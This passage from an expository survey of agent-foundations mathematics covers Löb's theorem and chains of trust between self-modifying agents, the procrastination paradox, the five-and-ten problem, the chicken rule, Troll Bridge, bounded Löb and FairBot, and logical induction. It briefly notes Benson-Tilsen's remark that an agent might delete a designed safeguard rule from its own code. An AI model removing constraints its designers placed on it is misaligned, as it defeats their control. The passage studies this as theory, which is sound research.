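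if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, then for each n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not code such a proof, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The argument that T₀ is consistent goes as follows.

1. Reasoning in ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that n is the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory in such a finite tower is consistent.
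2. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
3. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by exhibiting the contradiction. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.

If any later theory were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove both that the later theory was consistent and that it was inconsistent. All the theories are therefore consistent, so the added axioms are true and the theories are sound.

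An agent that can prove its successor's theory consistent has reason to trust the successor's proofs of simple generalizations, meaning claims whose individual cases can each be settled by a finite calculation. Suppose the successor proves that the agent will never destroy the world. If this were false, the agent would destroy the world at some particular time. In a computable world, a finite calculation would show this, so the successor's theory would prove it too and would be inconsistent. An agent can use this argument to approve an unlimited series of rewrites, provided that its goals have this form. Consistency alone isn't enough reason to trust a proof that something will eventually happen, because that claim has a different form.

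### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step, it presses the button unless it can prove that waiting is just as good. If the agent trusts its own future proofs, it can reason as follows: "Suppose I wait. At the next step, either I'll press the button, or I'll have proved that I'll press it later. Either way I'll press it eventually, so I can wait." The same reasoning works at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Yudkowsky described this in 2013 as the procrastination paradox.

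Waiting would be harmless if the agent had a known deadline. If it had only 100 steps, for example, it would know that it had to press the button by the last one. Without a deadline there is no last step, and at each step the agent relies on a later decision to press the button.

An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button at once because it can't prove that its later proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the reason ZFC avoids the paradox. Any method of removing the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

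A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, but an infinite chain of different theories can be consistent even when each one proves the full soundness schema for the next. Łełyk and Walsh present such a chain, constructed by Albert Visser. Each Tₙ adds the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ to a basic theory of arithmetic, unless some number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory. The consistency proof is the same as Fallenstein's. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced a similar chain for agents that modify themselves, and Fallenstein notes that the theories in that chain are consistent but unsound.

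Löb's theorem explains what goes wrong in Visser's chain. Let S be the sentence "every theory in the chain proves that set theory is inconsistent".

1. Suppose the basic theory proves S. Each Tₙ extends the basic theory, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves set theory inconsistent.
2. If Tₙ contains the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, it follows that Tₙ proves set theory inconsistent. If Tₙ doesn't contain the schema, then some number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory, and Tₙ can prove this by calculation. S is therefore true in both cases.
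3. The basic theory can carry out this argument, so it proves "if I can prove S, then S". By Löb's theorem, it proves S.

Every theory in the chain therefore proves that set theory is inconsistent, which is false if, as mathematicians believe, set theory is consistent.

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if a program can list an infinite chain of theories that extend PA, and each theory proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is true of the ordinary numbers.

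This also follows from a later theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh about sentences of the form "for every k there is an m such that, for every n, …", such as the claim that a sequence of estimates converges. They proved that no program can list an infinite chain of theories in which every such sentence that a theory proves is true, and each theory proves that this holds for the next. If any theory in a computable chain of full trust were sound, the next would be sound too, and so would all the later ones. Together they would form a chain that the theorem rules out.

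| Chain | What each theory proves about the next | Are the theories right? |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC with seven added soundness schemas | all its theorems are true | yes, but the chain ends |
| Fallenstein's infinite chain | its simple generalizations are true | yes |
| An infinite chain due to Pakhomov and Walsh | its theorems of the form "for every m there is an n such that …" are true | yes, for sentences of this form |
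| Visser's infinite chain | all its theorems are true | no |

Łełyk and Walsh ask whether chains too complicated for a program to list could do better, and the answer depends on how the chain is described in arithmetic. Such chains are of limited use to an agent that has to compute its successor's theory.

### Why the agents are consistent and wrong

Suppose successive agents use the theories in Visser's chain. Each can prove that a later agent will press the button, but none of them presses it. As with the machine that never halts, no contradiction follows, because each theory has nonstandard models in which an agent presses the button at a step greater than every ordinary number.

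In these models the chain of trust does end, at a nonstandard number that supposedly codes a contradiction in set theory. From that step on, the theories lose their soundness schemas. The agents reason as if they were in a very long but finite queue, where someone near the end could not justify waiting.

### The paradox with probabilities

Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that nearly the same paradox arises in Christiano's scheme, in which agents know their own credences almost exactly.

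Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, provide a simpler example. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number p, even if the program consults the oracle. It answers correctly, except that it may answer either way when the probability is exactly p.

Imagine one agent for each step, all of whom want somebody to press the button. Let aᵢ be the probability that agent i presses it. Let bᵢ be the probability, according to a program that consults the oracle, that agent i or a later one does. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may do anything if bᵢ₊₁ is 1. The probabilities must satisfy

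- aᵢ = 1 if bᵢ₊₁ < 1, and 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1 if bᵢ₊₁ = 1;
- bᵢ = 1 − (1 − aᵢ)(1 − bᵢ₊₁).

If some bᵢ were below 1, bᵢ₊₁ would also be below 1, by the second equation. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1. So every bᵢ is 1. The equations allow every agent to press, but they also allow aᵢ = 0 for all i, in which case no agent ever presses. Each bᵢ is then 1 only because the next one is, and the oracle gives probability 1 to a press that never happens. This violates Gaifman's condition, since the probability that one of the first n agents presses is 0 for every n.

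Discounting the future can prevent this. Suppose a press loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, and let vᵢ be the value at step i of what the agents will do from then on. If agent i waits, then vᵢ = 0.9 × vᵢ₊₁. If nobody ever presses, v₀ = 0.9ⁿ × vₙ for every n. Since no vₙ can exceed 1, v₀ must be 0, so the agents can't keep treating the eventual press as valuable. Fallenstein suggested the more general condition that sufficiently late actions have little effect on utility.

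Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to let agents with Fallenstein's infinite chain compare expected utilities. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, where the weights have a finite sum. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility at that step, between 0 and 1, if the agent now takes action a. The claim that a is at least as good as the default d is equivalent to the claim that, for all m and n,

Σₜ≤ₘ γₜ u(a, t) + Σₜ>ₘ γₜ ≥ Σₜ≤ₙ γₜ u(d, t).

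The left side uses the best possible outcome for a after step m, and the right side uses the worst possible outcome for d after step n. If the weights, their sum and the utilities are computable fractions, a finite calculation determines whether each case holds. The comparison is then a simple generalization, so an agent can trust its successor's proof of it.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer have the goal of pressing the button at some time, no matter when. It also gives very little weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, everything after the first thousand years has only about 1/23,000 of the total weight.

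A related approach, parametric polymorphism, treats the number of remaining steps as an unknown that falls with each successor. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the basic version can express only goals that divide into separate timesteps. A stronger version uses infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. A countdown can start at the first infinite ordinal, but its next value must be finite. An agent can therefore aim to do something eventually and delay choosing a deadline, though not forever.

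### Weaker logics and weaker arithmetic

The proof of Löb's theorem needs all three facts about provability, so another option is to give one of them up. Ahrenbach applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief. In the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. If the language contains self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem holds for knowledge, so the agent knows everything. The usual logic of belief fails similarly because it requires beliefs to be consistent. The agent therefore believes that its beliefs are consistent, and by Löb's theorem it then believes a contradiction.

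Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics drop the rule that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, along with the same rule for belief, and add a condition on belief. In one version, an agent believes A only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows A. These logics still imply that the agent knows that whatever it knows is true.

Dropping this rule doesn't keep the logic of knowledge consistent if the language contains self-referring sentences, and Ahrenbach thinks it should contain them. Let M be the sentence "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, then M would be true and the agent wouldn't know it, so the agent does not know M. That is M itself, so M is a theorem of the logic. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows M, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. It doesn't use the rule that Ahrenbach drops, so a consistent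 logic would have to weaken something else, perhaps the principle that agents know every theorem. The argument doesn't apply to belief in Ahrenbach's logics, because beliefs can be false.

An agent that believes whatever a theory such as PA proves can't drop the rule, because if it has a proof of A, it can prove by calculation that the proof exists.

Dan Willard instead weakened arithmetic itself to construct theories that prove their own consistency, at least for certain methods of proof. These theories start from subtraction and division, which never produce larger numbers, instead of addition and multiplication. They can't prove that every two numbers have a product, so Gödel's argument, which relies on coding long formulas as very large numbers, fails for them. They can still contain many truths of ordinary arithmetic, but an agent that used one would struggle with everyday claims about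 how large a calculation can grow. The consistency proof also would not establish that the agent's proofs of eventual success are reliable.

### Trust based on expected utility

In the most active recent approach, agents trust their successors based on expected utility instead of proof. In the discussion of *seeking collaborators*, a researcher says they lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and rely on less suspicious solutions. Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would trust themselves.

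Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of this kind. On their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version when it has the chance. Their agent follows a form of updateless decision theory, which chooses a response to each observation by its expected utility under the prior. A self-modifying action forces the agent's response to some other observation. The main theorem gives conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers such an action. The argument is roughly this:

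1. Forcing a later response is worth no more than acting normally now and making the same response later by choice. This assumes that the environment doesn't reward or punish self-modification as such.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a normal action now and a later response.
3. The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the response in that best combination, even though it doesn't know which response it will choose.
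4. It also knows that it will choose by the same rule, so it expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice open.

Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption in step 3, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax", is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also allows each modification to change only one response, and it requires an agent that can reason about its own expectations, which again calls for a scheme like Christiano's.

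A further assumption rules out coordination failures. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It wins $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, choosing red has an expected value of $4 and choosing green $2, so it chooses red. But it would willingly modify itself to choose green both times.

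These conditions are mostly about what the agent expects, so the theorem can't show that the agent's trust is deserved. A counter-inductivist who expects his later choices to be excellent could also satisfy the conditions and would see no reason to change.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption in step 3. If the agent's expectation falls short of the best value by at most ε, then no self-modification is better by more than ε, since the error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. For the agent to come to trust itself fully, learning must reduce ε to zero for all the relevant pairs of observations. The paper therefore moves to a model of agents that learn their estimates.

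Demski's programme also covers trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the AI safety training programme MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress by AI.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) prove a limit on this kind of trust. By their definitions, an AI system that is accurate and that people trust can't match human reasoning on every task. Their proofs resemble those of Gödel and Turing, and a program in Turing's style illustrates the idea. It queries the system about whether the program itself will ever halt, then halts if the system answers "no" and runs forever otherwise. Either "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so an accurate system must decline to answer, and the program runs forever. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate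 can conclude that the program never halts, but if the system gave that answer, the program would halt.

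## Spurious proofs about one's own actions

When an agent acts on proofs about its own actions, a proof's conclusion may be true only because the agent found the proof and acted on it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes a model of updateless decision theory (UDT) in which an agent decides entirely by proof. The world is a program that returns a payoff, and the agent is a program inside it that can read the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs, in a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), of sentences of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

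Suppose the agent cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers a simple version that spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. One would expect it to find no such proof. However, let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

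1. Suppose PA proves S. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning by examining the two programs, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
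4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This proof is spurious, but it is valid, PA is sound, and S is true. Unlike the agent in the closed room, which had a false belief that it never tested, this agent has no false beliefs. Its mistake is to use a material conditional to decide what to do. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is false only if the agent takes the $10 and gets something else, so taking the $5 makes it true. "If I take the $10, Santa Claus will appear" is true for the same reason. Further thought doesn't help, because the agent would only confirm that the proof is correct.

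*Embedded Agency* describes this agent as slightly rigged, since it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, analyses an agent that treats its actions more equally. For each action, it goes through a list of possible payoffs, asks an oracle whether PA proves that the action gives that payoff, and stores the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

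This agent can fail too. Suppose its list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and its list for the $5 bill starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, it would vacuously prove every sentence of the form "if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is u". The agent would then store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and would take the $5. So PA proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, then it doesn't". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

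### Playing chicken

Slepnev's full design includes a remedy suggested by Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe".

To see why the rule works, suppose PA proved that taking the $10 gives $0. PA also proves, from the code of the world, that taking the $10 gives $10. Together these imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA proves that as well. The rule then makes the agent take the $10, which means PA has proved something false. Since PA is sound, it can't prove that taking the $10 gives $0. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10 without using the rule.

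The argument assumes that the agent has an oracle for provability and that every action has a provable payoff. Slepnev points out that the second assumption often fails in games between players with different payoffs. With this rule, the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying and notes that the agent might delete the rule from its own code if it could.

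Changing the order of the search can have the same effect. If each list starts with the highest possible payoff, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make it store that payoff for taking the $10, so taking it would look as attractive as possible. Benson-Tilsen proves that this order, which is a form of playing chicken, is the only one that guarantees that this kind of agent takes the best action when the designer knows only the possible actions and payoffs.

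A more natural order is to check short proofs first. This works in the basic problem because the proofs that the $5 bill pays $5 and the $10 bill pays $10 are very short. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) explains why it fails in general. Suppose the world program runs a long computation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof has to follow the whole computation, but a spurious proof can be much shorter because it needs only the fact that the agent takes the $5. If the computation ended in a payoff of $0 instead, the agent might take the $5 because of the same kind of proof, and its choice would be correct only by accident.

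### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that defeats the chicken rule, and Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the reason counts as dumb if the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The agent can instead wade through a stream, which is worse than crossing the bridge safely but better than being on it when it explodes.

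| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Wade through the stream | 0 | 0 |

The agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves will give the payoff it is checking. It starts with +10, checking crossing and then wading, and moves on to 0 and finally −10. This order protects it from the five-and-ten problem.

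Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that wading gives 0, so the agent never gets as far as checking for −10. It must have crossed because PA proves that crossing gives +10 or that crossing gives 0.
3. Either result conflicts with C, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. It follows vacuously that PA proves crossing gives +10. This is the first thing the agent checks for, and such a proof makes it cross. PA can verify that the proof exists, so it also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
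5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

If PA is consistent, it proves no better payoff for crossing, so the agent wades. (The original post applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. The derivation above avoids the gap by applying the theorem to the whole of C.)

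Since the payoff for crossing is −10 only if PA is inconsistent, the agent also proves "if I crossed, my own reasoning would be inconsistent". This differs from the spurious proof about the $10, because PA cannot prove that the agent won't cross. PA has models in which the agent crosses, but they are all nonstandard, and in each of them some nonstandard number codes a contradiction in PA. The agent in effect judges crossing by what happens in those models. A program that crossed without reasoning about it would get +10.

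Wading is defensible for this agent, which acts only on proofs. It can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects only to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up.

### Troll Bridge with credences

The failure is harder to justify in an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose such an agent has coherent credences and is certain of everything PA proves. It calculates its expected payoff conditional on crossing and conditional on wading, then takes the action with the higher payoff, wading if they are equal. It can't do this calculation for an action to which it assigns credence 0, because that would mean dividing by zero, so it follows a chicken rule for credences and immediately takes any such action. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

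1. Suppose PA proves C, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of C. If its credence in crossing were above 0, its expected payoff from crossing would be −10, and it would have waded. So its credence in crossing was 0, and it crossed because of the rule.
3. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. PA therefore proves "if C is provable, then C", and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

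The agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it wades. The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in an explosion instead of 10, crossing would be worthwhile for anyone who gave a safe crossing more than about a one in ten million chance. The agent would still refuse, because it gives a safe crossing zero probability once it supposes that it crosses. Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help, since the troll can also punish crossings that result from ties.

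### Whether refusing is a mistake

Demski thinks the agent reasons badly about what would happen if it crossed. He compares the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks, "Only bad players put their queen in danger. A bad player would bungle the rest, so I'd better not." This reasoning would be circular if the player thought the move was bad only because they expected to play badly after making it.

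He also compares the problem to the Smoking Lesion, a standard example in decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. An agent following evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by treating it as evidence, would avoid smoking because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. The agent at the bridge similarly treats crossing as evidence that its logic has failed.

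Several readers defended the agent in the discussion of *Troll Bridge*. One summarized the agent's reasoning as follows. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which means that it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Another argued that the agent is right about the kind of agent it is, since anyone who knew its code and saw it cross should conclude that PA was inconsistent.

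Demski grants that this defence may work for the agent that relies only on proofs. It is much weaker for the agent with credences, which could have crossed as a calculated risk and has no reason apart from the proof itself to be certain of disaster. Another reader argued, it seems rightly, that the agent's conditional beliefs are correct for an onlooker trying to explain a crossing but are the wrong ones for deciding whether to cross.

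### Agents with limited search

Real agents can't search through proofs forever, so some people have doubted that these arguments apply to real agents. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument seems to confuse "S is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of S". A reader of *Troll Bridge* made a similar point. If "provable" means provable in PA, a limited agent might cross the bridge because it hasn't found the proof. If it means "found by the agent's search", the search yields only finitely many theorems, and the ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

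Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that does apply. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose a theory proves that, for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

If f grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof is when it shows that another proof exists, compared with that other proof. For practical theorem provers, Critch expects the longer proof's length to grow only in proportion to the other's, in which case f(k) would only need to outgrow every multiple of log k.

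The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while counting characters. Its key step proves a general statement about all large k in a fixed number of characters. Applying that statement to a particular k adds a limited amount of text plus the digits of k, whose number grows only like log k. The resulting proof therefore fits within the limit when k is large.

Critch's main example is a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they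 find it and cooperate, so by the bounded theorem there is such a proof. The result is surprising because each copy's choice depends on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. The self-fulfilling proof is useful here, but in the five-and-ten problem such a proof costs the agent $5.

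The theorem also covers an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S of at most k characters and takes the $10 otherwise. For every k, PA proves that if S has a proof of at most k characters, then S is true. So when k is large enough, S has a proof within the limit, and the agent takes the $5. The same reasoning applies to an agent at the bridge that checks every proof up to k characters and becomes certain of what it finds. The objection therefore fails for agents that search thoroughly and far enough. It may still apply to other agents, because the theorem doesn't specify how large k must be, and Demski concedes that a limited search might miss the relevant proof.

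### Uncertainty and forced exploration

An agent that knows its program perfectly can still be unsure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. *Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why this uncertainty often isn't enough to avoid these problems. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case in which it does. Second, uncertainty can make conditional expectations well defined without making them sensible. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it conditions on going right, it expects the consequences of being damaged, so it keeps going left even if the path on the right is better.

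Forced exploration, which corrected false fears in environments without traps, gives the agent experience of each action. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 at random learns that doing so pays $10. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent if other people respond to its reasons for acting. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, so the agent might learn that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would never hire an agent that stole deliberately.

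Troll Bridge exploits the same weakness. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule. Demski's troll treats both as dumb reasons to cross, so it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor eventually refuses to cross. The agent may cross for a long time, reliably collecting +10, then stop when it finds the proof that crossing would blow up the bridge.

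### Other ways to judge an action not taken

The remaining option is to evaluate actions by something other than proof or conditional probability. Causal decision theory uses a diagram of causes and effects. It sets the agent's action to a chosen value and calculates what follows, without inferring anything about why the agent acted that way. This solves the five-and-ten problem, since setting the action to "take the $10" gives $10. But as Soares and Fallenstein explain, the method requires a diagram in which a single node represents the agent's action. It is unclear how to draw one when the world also contains copies of the agent, or predictors that run its code.

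Scott Garrabrant conjectured that a result is a genuine consequence of an action if there is a short proof that the action leads to it. Eisenstat refuted this in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, the origin of Troll Bridge. In his example, action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always gives 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that action 1 gives 10. If it found one, PA would prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA would then be inconsistent and action 1 would give 0. This argument is a fairly short proof that action 1 gives 0. PA can also prove vacuously that action 1 gives 10, because running the agent shows that it takes action 2, but any proof that action 1 gives 10 is longer than the agent's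 limit. Under the conjecture, the genuine result of action 1 is therefore 0, although the intuitive answer is 10.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an improved version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* turns the original idea into a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible situations. This requires generalizing probability distributions, and a precise definition doesn't by itself answer Eisenstat's objection.

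In the discussion of his post, Demski favours having the agent learn from experience what an action would lead to. Its expectations have to match what happens whenever it takes the action, but they may contradict what it can prove about actions it doesn't take. An agent that had crossed many such bridges safely could then keep crossing. The drawback is that its expectations about actions no longer follow logical implication. Demski thinks any solution to Troll Bridge must involve something like this, since an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will also accept the proof that crossing leads to disaster.

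None of these works reports a test on a trained agent or a language model. Demski considers ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards without proving anything about themselves, and concludes that they don't have the same problem. If such an agent starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it crosses and keeps crossing. If the troll blows up the bridge every time the agent explores, the agent may learn to stay away, but Demski sees nothing wrong with avoiding an action that has turned out badly every time the agent tried it.

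## Logical induction: what one strong condition secures

A bookmaker who knows a logical fact that Ann doesn't know can be certain of winning money from her. Suppose she has credence 0.1 that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and he has calculated the digit. He buys a ticket on the claim from her if it is true and sells her one if it is false, so he profits either way. To be safe from every such bookmaker, she would have to know every logical fact, which no computable agent can do. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no efficient program can win unlimited amounts from the agent while risking a limited amount. A computer can meet this condition, which in the long run excludes many of the pathological beliefs that coherence allows.

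### Credences as prices

Each day, the agent assigns a credence to every sentence of a formal language. A credence of 0.6 is a price of 60 cents, at which anyone may buy or sell a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of theorems. By day n, for example, the list might contain everything PA proves in at most n characters.

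A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far, including that day's. The trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n².

A world labels every sentence true or false, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and making every theorem listed so far true. A trader's holdings have a value in each world, and later theorems rule out more worlds. A trader exploits the agent if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds still open on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

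For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 100, the trader is never down by more than $50. From then on, each share is worth a dollar in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world.

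A trader's strategy must be a continuous function of the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and selling at 50 cents or above, where it is false. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

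### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor in four steps.

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stop any program that exceeds its limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy with a budget of b dollars. Scale down the copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget in any open world.
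3. Combine the copies into one firm, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The copies' combined losses can never exceed $2. If some efficient trader could exploit the agent, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains.
4. Set prices at which the firm can't profit. Start from any set of prices, add to each the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell, and cut off the results at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this continuous adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing.

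The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program searches for fractions close enough to keep the firm's gain on day n at or below 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm then gains less than a dollar in total, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the agent.

### Coherence and patterns

If the credence in a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one. Every credence must therefore converge. The limits are also coherent. If, for example, A and B can't both be true but the limiting credence in "A or B" is below the sum of the limiting credences in A and in B, a trader can profit repeatedly by buying shares in "A or B" and selling shares in A and in B.

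An agent could become certain of every theorem in the limit just by waiting for the proofs, but a logical inductor can become confident in theorems before their proofs are found. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, the inductor's credence on day n in the nth theorem tends to 1, no matter how long the proofs are. This also limits the mistake from the first section, where an agent gave credence 1 to both possible outputs of a program until it could run the program. If the program can output only 0 or 1, the sum of a logical inductor's credences on day n in the two outputs for input n tends to 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could exploit the inductor as the bookmaker exploited Ann.

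The criterion also rules out permanent counter-induction. Suppose a fraction p of the sentences in a sequence is true, PA can decide all of them, and no efficient method picks out a subsequence with a different frequency. The credence in each new sentence then tends to p. If the digits of π are hard to predict in this sense, the credence that a distant digit is a 7 tends to 10%. A counter-inductivist who saw one theorem after another would keep lowering the price of the next, and a trader who kept buying would gain without limit.

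### Non-Dogmatism

Suppose PA can't refute A, but the credence in A falls towards 0. A trader with one dollar can then buy a share in A each time its price halves.

| Price falls below | Total spent | Shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 1 |
| 25 cents | 75 cents | 2 |
| 12.5 cents | 87.5 cents | 3 |

The trader never spends more than a dollar, but the number of shares grows without limit. Because PA can't refute A, there is always an open world in which A is true and every share is worth a dollar. The trader therefore exploits the agent unless the limiting credence in A is above 0. By a similar argument, the limit is below 1 unless PA proves A. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem Non-Dogmatism.

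Unlike Cromwell's rule, the theorem concerns only the limit, so a logical inductor can give A a credence of 0 on some day. It can later raise that credence, because it doesn't update by conditionalization.

A further theorem, the Occam Bounds, gives a minimum distance from certainty. If PA can't refute A, the limiting credence in A is at least

C × 2⁻ᴷ,

where K is again the length of the shortest program, here one that outputs A, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. If PA doesn't prove A, the limit is at most 1 − C × 2⁻ᴷ. For a sentence with a 100-bit program, the lower bound is about C × 10⁻³⁰. The theorem gives no minimum for C, which depends on the choice of machine, as the constants in Solomonoff's theory do.

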